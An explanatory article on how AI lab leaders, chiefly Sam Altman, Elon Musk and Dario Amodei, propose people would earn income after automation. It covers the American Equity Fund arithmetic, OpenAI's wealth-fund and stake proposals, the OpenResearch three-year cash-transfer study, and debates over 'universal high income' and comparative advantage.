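# What AI lab leaders have said about income, work and meaning after automation

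## Who would own what AI produces? Sam Altman's plan and OpenAI's later proposals

Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Elon Musk heads the AI company xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. All three expect AI to do most or all of the work that people now do for pay, and have discussed how people would live afterwards.

The best-known proposal is universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of income or work. The case for it in an age of AI rests on the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes mainly to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. When a company replaces a clerk with software, some of the clerk's old wage goes to the firm that owns the software, some may stay with the company's shareholders, and some may reach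 customers as lower prices. If this happens across the economy, wealth collects with those who "own the robots", in the words of Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. The share has drifted down since about 1970, long before today's AI, so the figure alone isn't evidence that AI caused the fall.

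If workers' share of income falls, a government can compensate by taxing the owners of capital and sending everyone money, or by giving everyone a stake in the capital itself. Altman has leaned toward shared ownership since 2021.

### Moore's Law for Everything

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) argues that once a machine can do a task, nobody will pay a person much more than the machine costs, so the price of many kinds of labor "will fall toward zero". He expects goods to get cheaper too, because wages are a large cost at many stages of production. His example is a house that robots build with solar power from materials they mine on site. It would cost little more than renting the robots, and that rent would drop once robots make other robots.

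Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. After ten years, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000. But the robots in his housing example build on "land you already own", and later in the essay he expects land prices to rise faster than they used to, because land is one of the few things nobody can make more of. Housing could therefore be among the last things to get cheap for people who don't already own land.

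Low prices also don't help people who have no income. Governments have mostly dealt with inequality by taxing income progressively, but Altman thinks this has not worked very well and will work "much, much worse" when many jobs no longer create much economic value. A tax on wages raises little if wages are small. He therefore proposes that the state tax companies and land, which he expects to hold most of the wealth.

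Altman would tax a company's value rather than its profits, because firms can hide profits, defer them or move them abroad. His proposal for land draws on Henry George, the nineteenth-century American political economist, who argued that a plot gains value mostly from what other people build around it, so society has a fair claim to the gain.

The last step is to give the proceeds directly to citizens, partly as shares. People who own part of the economy want it to grow, and Altman counts on this to keep a country united when most of its income no longer comes through jobs.

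The plan would create an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would pay it 2.5% of their market value, most easily by issuing new shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of shares and dollars to spend on anything, but could not sell or borrow against future distributions. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could let the tax accumulate for a limited number of years until they went public. A constitutional amendment would fix the range of the tax to stop voters from repeatedly increasing their own payments. The rates would start low and reach 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed.

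### The arithmetic

Altman put US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in ten years, and took off 15% because a taxed asset is worth less to its owner. With 250 million adults, the sum runs like this:

| | 2021 value | Doubled | Less 15% | Tax at 2.5% | Per adult, per year | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50tn | $100tn | $85tn | $2.125tn | $8,500 | Shares |
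| Private land | $30tn | $60tn | $51tn | $1.275tn | $5,100 | Cash |
| Total | $80tn | $160tn | $136tn | $3.4tn | $13,600 | |

Altman estimates the result at about $13,500 per adult. Only $5,100 of that is cash. The rest is stock, which a person without a wage would have to sell to buy groceries. Half of the total comes from the assumed doubling in values. At 2021 values, the same tax yields $6,800 per adult, of which $2,550 is cash.

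Some people who receive money from the land tax also have to pay it in cash. In the doubled case, land is worth $204,000 per adult, and anyone who owns that much pays $5,100 and gets $5,100 back. Renters keep the full $5,100, while a retired couple on a valuable plot could easily pay more than they receive.

The timing doesn't quite fit either. Altman gives $13,500 as the payment ten years on, at the full rate, even if AI does not speed up growth. But the full rate would not apply until GDP had grown by 50%, which by his own account took 13 years in the run-up to 2019. Growing that much in ten years requires about 4.1% a year, compared with about 3.2% over 13 years. Without some acceleration, then, the payment in year ten would be less than $13,500.

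Altman's $50 trillion figure is now old. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders valued a half share in the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion in June 2026. Those companies would therefore be worth about $14 trillion in total, more than a quarter of Altman's figure for all American companies five years earlier. Under Altman's formula, each extra $10 trillion of company value would add $850 a year per adult, all of it in shares.

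### A tax economist's objections

In January 2022 GovAI, an AI governance research group, brought Altman together with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution. According to the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale liked much of the plan. He said Altman was "exactly right" about the income tax, because it has shifted away from capital and toward labor, so a government that relies on it more would mostly be taxing work. Gale also loved "the idea of making everybody an owner".

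The plan would be hard to administer. If the state taxes companies and land, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If the state then taxes those too, someone has to value every painting every year, though most paintings never come up for sale. Governments tend to give up and exempt such things, which shrinks the tax base.

Altman replied that this was why he had proposed a tax on companies instead of a wealth tax on people. A company has a share price, and the state can take some of its shares. A billionaire who escapes the tax by buying a yacht does little harm, because the yacht's value will not compound. That is a decent answer for listed companies, but it is weaker for a company like OpenAI, whose valuation comes from private funding rounds. It is also weaker for land, where the essay relies on federal assessors or on local governments that would have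 to reassess whenever sale prices differed too much from their estimates.

Robert Long, in the audience, asked how to work out what share of a global company's revenue is American, since the essay relies on such a test to stop firms from moving abroad. Altman said companies already report revenue by region. He hoped all countries would one day agree on a single rate but conceded this was "probably a pipe dream". Gale was less worried about this than Altman, because the US already taxes foreign corporations on their American income.

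Gale's other objection concerns what the money would buy. Some services become more expensive because the work in them hardly speeds up, a tendency economists call Baumol's cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. Health care and education also involve a lot of labor and human contact, and Gale doubted that Moore's law would apply to them as quickly as it did to computers. He thought Altman could claim a victory even if only half the economy doubled its productivity every four years. The rising prices of health care and education also worry Altman, who writes in the essay that redistribution alone won't work if their costs keep soaring.

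Whether the cost disease goes away depends largely on whether patients and pupils will accept a machine. In his essay, Altman imagines AI doctors better than any human one and AI teachers that can see exactly what a student has missed, but people who still want a person in the room will keep paying for one. Altman told the same seminar that there would be a big class of areas where people want a connection to another human, which somewhat supports Gale's argument.

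Ben Garfinkel asked why the state should hand out shares rather than tax capital and pay people the money. Gale said it makes little difference in the short run, but people are more likely to hold on to shares than to cash, so many more households might build up savings over ten or twenty years. Altman's reasons were more political. He argued that people given $3,000 would resent Amazon's founder when the company rose by 25% the next year, but would be delighted if they had been given an Amazon share instead. Both answers assume that people keep the shares, but those who have lost their wages, for whom the scheme matters most, would be the first to sell.

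Altman told the seminar to take his technological forecasts seriously but warned that "my economic and policy predictions are probably bad". One of his technological forecasts, from the 2021 essay, was that within five years software would read legal documents and give medical advice, which it now does.

### From cash to compute

While Altman was making the case for ownership, he was also backing a large study of plain cash payments. In May 2024, shortly before its results came out, he wondered on the All-In podcast whether something better than UBI might exist. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes his remarks. He described "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which he called GPT-7. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. "You own part of the productivity,"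 he said. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

A basic income in compute pays well only while compute is scarce. In the same interview, Altman hoped for intelligence "too cheap to meter", and if OpenAI achieves that, a person who tries to live by reselling their slice of compute will find few buyers. A share in the company that sells the compute, however, can keep its value as the price per unit falls, provided that sales volume grows faster than the price drops and competitors don't take the profit.

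Altman returned to the idea in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He described two possible futures, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. In one, powerful AI is free and makes everyone far more productive. In the other, its value goes to its owners, and society has to find a new way to share wealth. For the second, he wanted people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" and did not think monthly checks would be good for them, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. He suggested what he called "universal basic wealth", in which each of the world's eight billion people would get a trillion tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their models' work. People could trade their tokens, pool them for a project or sell them.

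The tokens would at least go to everyone on Earth, while the American Equity Fund would cover only the United States. When Jenny Xiao asked at the GovAI seminar what would happen to countries without AI companies to tax, Altman said only that the world would eventually need a global solution.

By April 30, 2026, Altman had told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now wanted collective ownership, which "could be in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks objected in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes of this kind risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on a company, and that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive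 taxes. The objection applies more strongly to compute than to equity, because a person can sell a share and spend the money anywhere, whereas the value of a claim on one company's model depends on that company's terms of service.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Earlier that April, OpenAI had published a 13-page policy paper. Its main proposal is a national public wealth fund that would hold a range of assets across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, reported that AI companies would provide part of the starting money. In the passage that Moneywise quotes, OpenAI left policymakers and the companies to decide together how much.

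OpenAI wants the government to get less of its tax revenue from payroll and other labor income and more from corporate income and capital gains, and it suggests a tax on automated labor. Its reason is that taxes on wages fund Social Security and much of the rest of the American safety net, and that revenue could collapse if AI takes over the work. It also wants benefits to expand automatically when job losses pass preset thresholds.

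Some of this seems inconsistent with what Altman had said before. In 2021 he rejected profits as a tax base because firms can hide them, and a corporate income tax is a tax on profits. In 2022 Gale considered Bill Gates's version of the levy on automated labor and called it a really bad idea. Gale argued that nobody can say what a robot is, since any definition broad enough to be useful would also cover washing machines and Microsoft Windows.

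The 2021 essay also gave a tax rate, so readers can check its arithmetic. Lichtenberg found no corporate tax rate in the 2026 paper. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dismissed the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that presents the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Leicht's charge is hard to test because it is about motive, but the proposed fund has no stated size, so it commits nobody to anything.

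### Five percent or fifty

On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate the shares and other AI companies would put similar stakes into the same public fund, though none had agreed to. According to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, Altman and his colleagues had in mind something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money.

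At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would be worth $42.6 billion. Divided among 250 million adults, that is a one-time payment of about $170 each. If every large AI company contributed 5%, the total would be $700 billion of their combined $14 trillion value, or $2,800 per adult. A fund that paid out 5% of that a year would send each adult $140 annually.

Senator Sanders wants the law to require a stake ten times as large. Under a bill he introduced on June 18, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. At current valuations, the fund would hold $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in the country, including children, a little over $1,000. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published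 in the New York Times, Sanders argued that AI is made out of humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public has a claim on the earnings from it. He quoted OpenAI's own proposal for a wealth fund in support.

Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit, so it is unclear where the plan's 5% dividend would come from. "We will see what happens," Sanders told reporters. The fund could sell shares to raise the money, but then the public's half would shrink every year. Altman's 2021 design avoids this by paying people in shares, which they could sell themselves.

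Altman asked to meet Sanders in June and they talked for nearly an hour. He agreed that the public should own equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%. The tax he proposed in his 2021 essay would also bring public ownership to 50%, but slowly. A company that gives up 2.5% of its equity every year has given up about 5% after two years and half after about 27. The offer to Washington therefore amounts to roughly two years of that tax, from one company.

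The larger disagreement is probably about control. Under the 2021 plan, the votes that come with the shares would be spread among 250 million people. Sanders would give them to a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, whose job would be to block company decisions that hurt the public. The Next Web noted that nobody had settled what voting rights the government's shares would carry under OpenAI's offer, or how they would fit with the nonprofit foundation that owns 26% of OpenAI and legally controls it.

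Owning part of an AI company also gives the government a reason to regulate it less strictly. In the same weeks, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in that decision. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a PR stunt, and one who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was a political move to win favor with the administration. But Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials in private well before Sanders went public, Fortune (2026) reported.

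President Trump liked the idea and spoke in June of "a partnership with the American public". But a deal would probably need an act of Congress, Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Trump's February 2025 order to plan a sovereign wealth fund had produced no fund by June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. A stake also wouldn't by itself pay anyone. The government already owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares rose by nearly 400% in the year after the purchase. Income from such holdings goes back to the government with no set purpose, and a commentator in Fortune (2026) found no rule that would send the income from AI shares to people who had lost work or pay to AI.

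## What happened when people were given $1,000 a month for three years?

In January 2016, five years before he proposed the American Equity Fund, Altman advertised for someone to study what happens when people are given cash. He was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and he posted the advertisement on its blog. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) wrote that he was fairly confident the whole country would adopt some version of the idea as technology eliminated traditional jobs. He wanted to know whether people with a guaranteed income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy and fulfilled, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received.

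In May, Altman (2016) announced in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* that he had hired Elizabeth Rhodes from more than 1,000 applicants. Rhodes had just finished a doctorate in social work and political science. She would start with a pilot in Oakland to work out how to pay people and collect data. Fortune (2016) reported that the pilot would involve fewer than 100 people and last six to 12 months.

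Rhodes later led the full study at OpenResearch, a nonprofit that began as Y Combinator's research arm and took its present name in 2020. Altman sits on its board, according to OpenResearch's *About us* page, but he did not co-write the study's papers. Rhodes wrote them with her colleague Patrick Krause and four academics from the universities of Toronto, Illinois, Michigan and California.

The payments totaled almost $40 million. *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024) reported that $24 million of this came from OpenAI through OpenResearch. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that OpenResearch had received more than $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit arm and had other private donors. Public research grants helped pay for the data collection and analysis. The researchers registered their planned analyses in advance, which leaves less room to shape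 results to suit a donor.

### How the experiment worked

The main account is *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), a working paper last revised in January 2026. The researchers enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Household income could be no more than three times the federal poverty level. It averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so an extra $12,000 a year raised it by about 40%. Most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, so they did not sign up expecting $1,000.

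Everyone received $50 a month at first. The researchers then randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. Because the choice was random, the two groups should have been alike in everything else, including traits that surveys don't measure.

According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, 58% of the people who got $1,000 a month had jobs at enrollment, during the pandemic, and 72% had jobs by the end. Employment in the control group rose from 59% to 74%, so the economic recovery, rather than the cash, explains the increase.

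The $50 gave the control group a reason to keep answering questions. If many of them had dropped out, the researchers would have been comparing the recipients with an unrepresentative group. But 97% of participants answered the main survey halfway through, and 96% answered the one near the end. Because the control group received $50 a month, the experiment measures the effect of an extra $950 a month rather than the full $1,000.

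Besides surveys, the researchers used wage records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies, college records, credit reports and blood samples. Participants also filled in time diaries on a phone app, recording a whole day in 15-minute blocks.

### The effect on work

People who received $1,000 a month worked less than the control group. The table compares the latest estimates with those in the July 2024 version of the paper by Vivalt and colleagues, which made the news.

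| | Control group average | Effect, January 2026 (standard error) | Effect, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | 63% | −4.1 points (1.7) | −2.0 points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 (0.6) | −1.3 to −1.4 |
| Own wages per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 ($900) | |
| Own total income per year, without the transfers | $33,500 | −$1,800 | −$1,500 |
| Weekly hours, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 (0.8) | |

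A standard error shows how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of it. The share of people in work probably fell by between one and seven percentage points, and weekly hours by between almost zero and two and a half. The range for wages just includes zero. The $1,800 has no standard error because the researchers assembled it from several estimates.

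The biggest change between the versions is that the estimated fall in the share of people with jobs doubled. In the 2026 version, surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 percentage points, while state wage records alone show 6.6. The records don't depend on anyone's memory or candor, but they leave out gig work and some contractors, and the researchers could match only some of the participants to them. The researchers prefer the combined estimate of 4.1 points. The early headlines were therefore about right on hours but probably understated how many people were out of work because of the cash.

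The $1,000 group received $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. By the same estimates, their income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year, or about 16 cents for each extra dollar they received.

Partners and other adults in the home also worked less. Not counting the payments, household income fell by about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each dollar received, leaving the household 72 cents better off. The July 2024 version of the paper put the loss per dollar at a minimum of 12 cents for the individual and 21 cents for the household.

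The household figure is a rough estimate. Participants' answers implied a fall of $4,300 in household income, or 38 cents per dollar. The researchers scaled this down because the same kind of question had overstated the fall in individual income when they checked it against more detailed data. The correction is reasonable, but they couldn't check it directly because they hadn't asked for a breakdown of what the other adults in the household earned.

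Much of the fall came from people leaving their main job or taking longer to find one, rather than dropping a second job. The average spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. The effects grew over time, though recipients may have begun to catch up near the end, when they also searched harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

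The researchers asked about 35 aspects of job quality, from pay and training to how bosses treat people, and found no improvement, although supporters of basic income often argue that security lets people hold out for better jobs. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower among recipients, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Large individual gains were rare, but Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, reported on a woman who used the money to take a pay cut for a job with prospects and now earns close to six figures.

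Education didn't rise significantly either. Participants in their twenties seemed to get somewhat more of it, but the difference could be chance, and older participants got slightly less, if anything. The cash made people more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks. Few started one because of the money, although the data can't rule out an increase of up to 2.5 percentage points in the share who did. The new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in an apartment block.

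Most of the freed time went to leisure. The diaries rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job searches or self-improvement. That partly answers Altman's question about video games, though a few extra hours of rest can mean different things to different people. Baggott described Maggie, a single mother of eight who drove a school bus and also cared for disabled adults. For someone like her, the average cut in hours would free enough time to watch most of a movie each week.

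### Money, health and children

Participants reported spending $284 a month more than the control group. OpenResearch calculated that $65 of the increase went to food, $52 to rent and $49 to transportation. Eva Vivalt, the Toronto economist who led the employment paper, told Baggott that perhaps 1% of the transfers went on things like gambling, smoking and alcohol.

For each extra dollar recipients were given, their reported spending rose by about 30 cents and their household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents, while their net worth barely changed. The researchers could not trace the remaining 44 cents or so, but they think most of it was also spent, because people tend to forget purchases when surveyed. Recipients put some money in the bank but also took on more debt. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption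 and Household Balance Sheets* that large temporary payments may not lastingly improve the finances of young, poor households.

Altman had also asked whether people would be happy. In the first year, recipients were happier and more satisfied with their lives. By the second year the difference was no longer statistically significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues link this to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to better circumstances and return to their earlier level of happiness. They also point out that some lottery winners stay happier.

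*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and food insecurity. Both fell a good deal in the first year, and then the advantage disappeared. The Decoder suggested that the pandemic, rising food prices and the end of aid programs were to blame. But the control group lived through these too, so they explain the fading only if they hit recipients harder or canceled out the benefit of the extra cash. Rhodes told Ludden that another possible cause was car repairs, since some people bought cars that then broke down.

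Physical health did not improve, either in people's own reports or in blood tests for things like diabetes risk and cholesterol, though recipients spent about $20 a month more on medicine and treatment and used hospitals and dentists more. Miller and colleagues note in the September 2024 version of their paper that this care could improve health later. The estimates rule out an improvement of more than 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ) in the overall physical health score, so the study did not miss a moderate benefit, at least within three years.

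Krause, Rhodes and colleagues published the results for parents in July 2025, in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*. The participants' households included more than 4,000 children. Parents who got the cash spent 12.6% more on items for their children and said they supervised them more closely, with the poorest parents improving most. Yet the parents who got the cash also reported more stress and behavior problems in their children, though they may simply have been noticing more. School records showed no consistent change in attendance, discipline or the other outcomes the researchers checked.

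OpenResearch announced "clear improvements in parenting quality" based on a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically solid but small. After interviewing 117 parents, OpenResearch said the cash had transformed the way many of them structured their time. One father said that when he learned of the payments, he asked his boss for fewer hours so he could be with his four-year-old son. The time diaries show no such shift on average, so these stories probably describe a minority.

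### Was the fall in work small or costly?

Jesús Gerena runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programs. In Fortune (2024), he accepted that recipients worked slightly less and earned less, but objected to the conclusion that cash makes people "less productive", which he thought rested on stereotypes about the poor. OpenResearch also called the reduction in work modest in its *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024) and stressed that recipients stayed engaged in work.

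Vivalt gave a further reason not to treat the fall as a failure. Many welfare programs penalize work by paying people less as they earn more. This program didn't, so on her view, people who worked less valued the time more than the 28 cents of household income they gave up. The government also lost little, about 4 cents in tax for each dollar transferred.

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute who also advises OpenResearch, is more worried. He told Ludden that research so far shows a limited effect on work, but he fears that a permanent program would deepen a long decline in employment among some groups. He would rather top up low wages. If someone lost a $40,000 job to automation and the only other job available paid $25,000, the government could add $15,000, but only if the person took the job.

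Some of the study's results support Strain. The effect on work grew over the three years, and participants' partners also worked less. Vivalt and colleagues call the total reduction in work "fairly substantial" and found no gains in skills or job quality to offset it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities read the early results as young adults moving from work to school, which would make the lost hours an investment. The evidence for that reading has weakened. The 2024 summary said younger participants "may pursue more formal education", while the 2026 summary mentions only larger estimates that are not statistically significant.

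Results from other trials are more favorable to cash. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute review of 30 randomized pilots, estimates that they raised employment by an average of 0.8 points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Most American pilots have been smaller or shorter than OpenResearch's, or paid less, so OpenResearch's estimate deserves more weight than the average when judging the effect of $1,000 a month over several years.

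The two camps disagree more about how to value the fall in work than about its size. People who count a parent's free evening as a benefit see some gain when a household works 5% less. Taxpayers who want the payments to raise incomes may object that each dollar adds only 72 cents.

### What the study can tell us about automation

That dispute matters only while employers want the work. The payments ran during a recovery in which low wages were rising fast, so a recipient who turned down a shift gave up meaningful income, and the economy lost some output. If machines did most jobs, society would lose very little when someone chose not to look for work, and the study's central finding would mostly not matter.

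The money also supplemented wages instead of replacing them. People in the control group averaged about $22,000 a year in wages. If automation had taken all of that, payments of $12,000 a year would have covered a little over half. The experiment shows what poor adults do when they become somewhat better off, so it isn't evidence of how people would cope if automation took their jobs and the payments left them poorer than before.

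Participants knew from the start that the payments would last three years, so quitting a career would have been risky. A lifelong income might lead many more people to stop working. It might also let them plan for a long degree or a business that takes years to become profitable. In *On the UBI Paper*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the experiment a very good test of giving people money and a weaker test of UBI. He also quotes the philanthropist John Arnold, who thought a trial would need to last at least five years and perhaps many more.

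Finally, a universal payment could change rents, wages and what people think of a neighbor without a job, which payments to 1,000 people spread across 19 counties can't do. In his 2016 post, Altman set aside the effect on living costs as beyond the study's scope. Donors funded the experiment, so nobody's taxes went up to pay for it. Giving 250 million American adults $12,000 each would cost $3 trillion a year, close to what the taxes Altman proposed in 2021 on companies and land would raise after both had doubled in value.

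The fading gains in well-being may be more relevant to life after automation than the employment results, since they suggest that a modest extra income doesn't keep making people happier. But most participants had jobs or could look for one, and the study did not test how they would feel without that option. Altman, who has since come to prefer shared ownership to cash, declined to discuss the first results with Ludden. The researchers asked participants for permission to follow their administrative records for 30 years, so those records may later show some of the long-term effects on work and earnings.

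## Where would income come from, according to Elon Musk and Dario Amodei?

At VivaTech in Paris in May 2024, Elon Musk said that if AI turns out well, probably none of us will have a job, goods and services will be plentiful, and there will be "universal high income" instead of universal basic income. His version would provide far more than $1,000 a month, enough for everyone to live well rather than just cover necessities.

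In April 2026 Musk wrote on X that the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI is a high income "via checks issued by the Federal government". Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* quotes the post in full. In June he spoke of the need to "issue money to people".

Musk has not said how large the checks would be, who would get them, when they would start or whether any tax would pay for them. He repeated the forecast at the White House on September 29, adding that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Musk answered that jobs have always changed, but did not say who would pay for the care.

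He doesn't say how high the income would be. If it were $60,000 a year, for example, paying it to all of the United States' about 270 million adults would cost about $16 trillion a year. That is slightly more than the roughly $15.7 trillion American employers paid in wages and benefits in 2025, and about half of all national income.

The political philosopher Karl Widerquist gives a much smaller figure. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he writes that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, an estimate he calculated with the economist Jack Rossbach. That is only about $3,000 per adult, so it makes sense only as a net cost, which excludes the money households pay back in tax. Most households would pay back some or all of their check. The net cost of Musk's $16 trillion would also be smaller than the full amount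 as long as most people still earn wages. If automation eliminates those wages, most people will become net recipients, and the net cost will rise toward the full amount.

### Would the checks cause inflation?

Musk says prices would not rise, because he expects AI and robots to increase output by much more than the amount of money grows. The basic idea is sound, since prices depend on how much people spend compared with how much there is to buy. If both grow at the same rate, prices stay the same. But if new money raises total spending by 50% while output rises by 20%, prices go up by 25%, because 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25.

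Those figures roughly fit the $60,000 check. Americans spend around $32 trillion a year on goods and services, so $16 trillion of newly created money would raise total spending by about half if people spent each new dollar once within the year. The US economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year, but Amodei thinks powerful AI might sustain growth of up to 20%. Powerful AI is his term for AI that is more capable than leading human experts in most fields and can run in millions of copies.

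Taxes would change the result. If the government taxes one person $60,000 and gives the money to another, total spending rises only to the extent that the second person spends more of it than the first would have.

It is harder to tell whether checks that replace lost wages would raise prices. A laid-off clerk who gets $60,000 from the government instead of an employer spends no more than before, but the employer keeps the money it used to pay in wages. If it cuts its prices, that offsets the new money from the government. If it spends the savings on chips, or its shareholders spend them, total spending rises, and prices rise too unless output keeps up.

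Robots can't make more land, so when everyone has more to spend, people bid up the price of good locations even if average prices hold steady. Part of each tenant's check then goes to the landlord. Altman's land tax would recover some of that gain, but Musk has proposed nothing similar.

Widerquist calls Musk's prediction about inflation possible but naïve, and says nobody can rely on it to fund an income every year. He argues that the government would eventually have to discourage wealthier people from spending, and he thinks a well-targeted tax is the best way to do that. He also considers "universal high income" a rebranding of basic income, because advocates of basic income have argued for decades for the highest payment an economy can sustain.

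Musk's best reply would be to tie the size of the check to output. If output grew by 20% a year while spending stood still, prices would fall by about 17%, and the government would have good reason to create money to prevent that. It could issue about $6.4 trillion in the first year, or nearly $24,000 per adult, without pushing prices up. Five years later, at the same growth rate, it could issue about $59,000 per adult. At 3% growth, the amount would start at about $3,600. These figures assume that banks aren't creating much new money. Musk's claim therefore depends heavily on growth that no large modern economy has had. Until that growth arrives, most of a high income would have to come from taxes.

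Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects to the checks even if prices stay flat. Machines have taken over tasks for about 300 years, and the total number of jobs has kept rising. The magazine's example is translation, which software has done fairly well for a long time. In 2023 the journalist Timothy Lee found that translation had become cheaper and customers were buying more of it. Some translators had moved into legal and medical work, some used AI to get more done, and others had left the trade. If AI follows this pattern, people will need to find new jobs, and a generous check would encourage them to stay home instead.

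A $60,000 check is five times what OpenResearch paid its participants, and that smaller payment lowered the share of people in work by about four percentage points. So Reason is probably right about what would happen if the government sent out such checks today. But the objection is much weaker if the new jobs never appear, and Musk could answer it by raising the payment only as paid work disappears. He hasn't said he would. Widerquist thinks both sides are focused on the wrong problem. US unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, but after decades of automation many people have low pay and insecure jobs, so he wants the income introduced now.

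### Amodei's argument about comparative advantage

*Reason* predicts that people will keep some comparative advantage over machines. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because their relative strengths differ. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts this argument for the short term but not for the long term.

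Amodei starts with a job that AI can do 90% of. The person concentrates on the other 10% and gets ten times as much of that part done, so an hour of their work is worth more. For example, an accountant who needs to check only the difficult entries can handle ten clients instead of one. This raises pay only if there are enough clients, and he expects there will be, because cheaper work also creates new jobs around whatever AI does well.

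Next, AI overtakes people at the remaining 10% too. People can still earn a living if AI is expensive or inefficient at some tasks, or if it needs different resources from people. Physical work may last longest. But in the long run, Amodei expects AI to become so capable and cheap that these conditions no longer hold and "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

Even if comparative advantage still holds and people may still have jobs, wages can be too low to live on. Suppose an hour of AI time costs $1 and yields 1,000 repairs, so each repair costs a tenth of a cent. A person who makes two repairs an hour can't earn more than a fifth of a cent an hour, because customers who had to pay more would use the AI instead.

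People could still earn a living from repairs if AI time were scarce. If other businesses will pay $10,000 an hour for the same AI, each AI repair costs $10, and a person can earn $20 an hour. The AI is then used for the more valuable work, and people do the repairs. The argument therefore depends on whether the world can build chips and power stations faster than it finds valuable uses for AI. Amodei assumes that it can, at least eventually. Someone who expects a lasting shortage of computing power can accept everything else he says about AI and still expect people to earn a decent wage.

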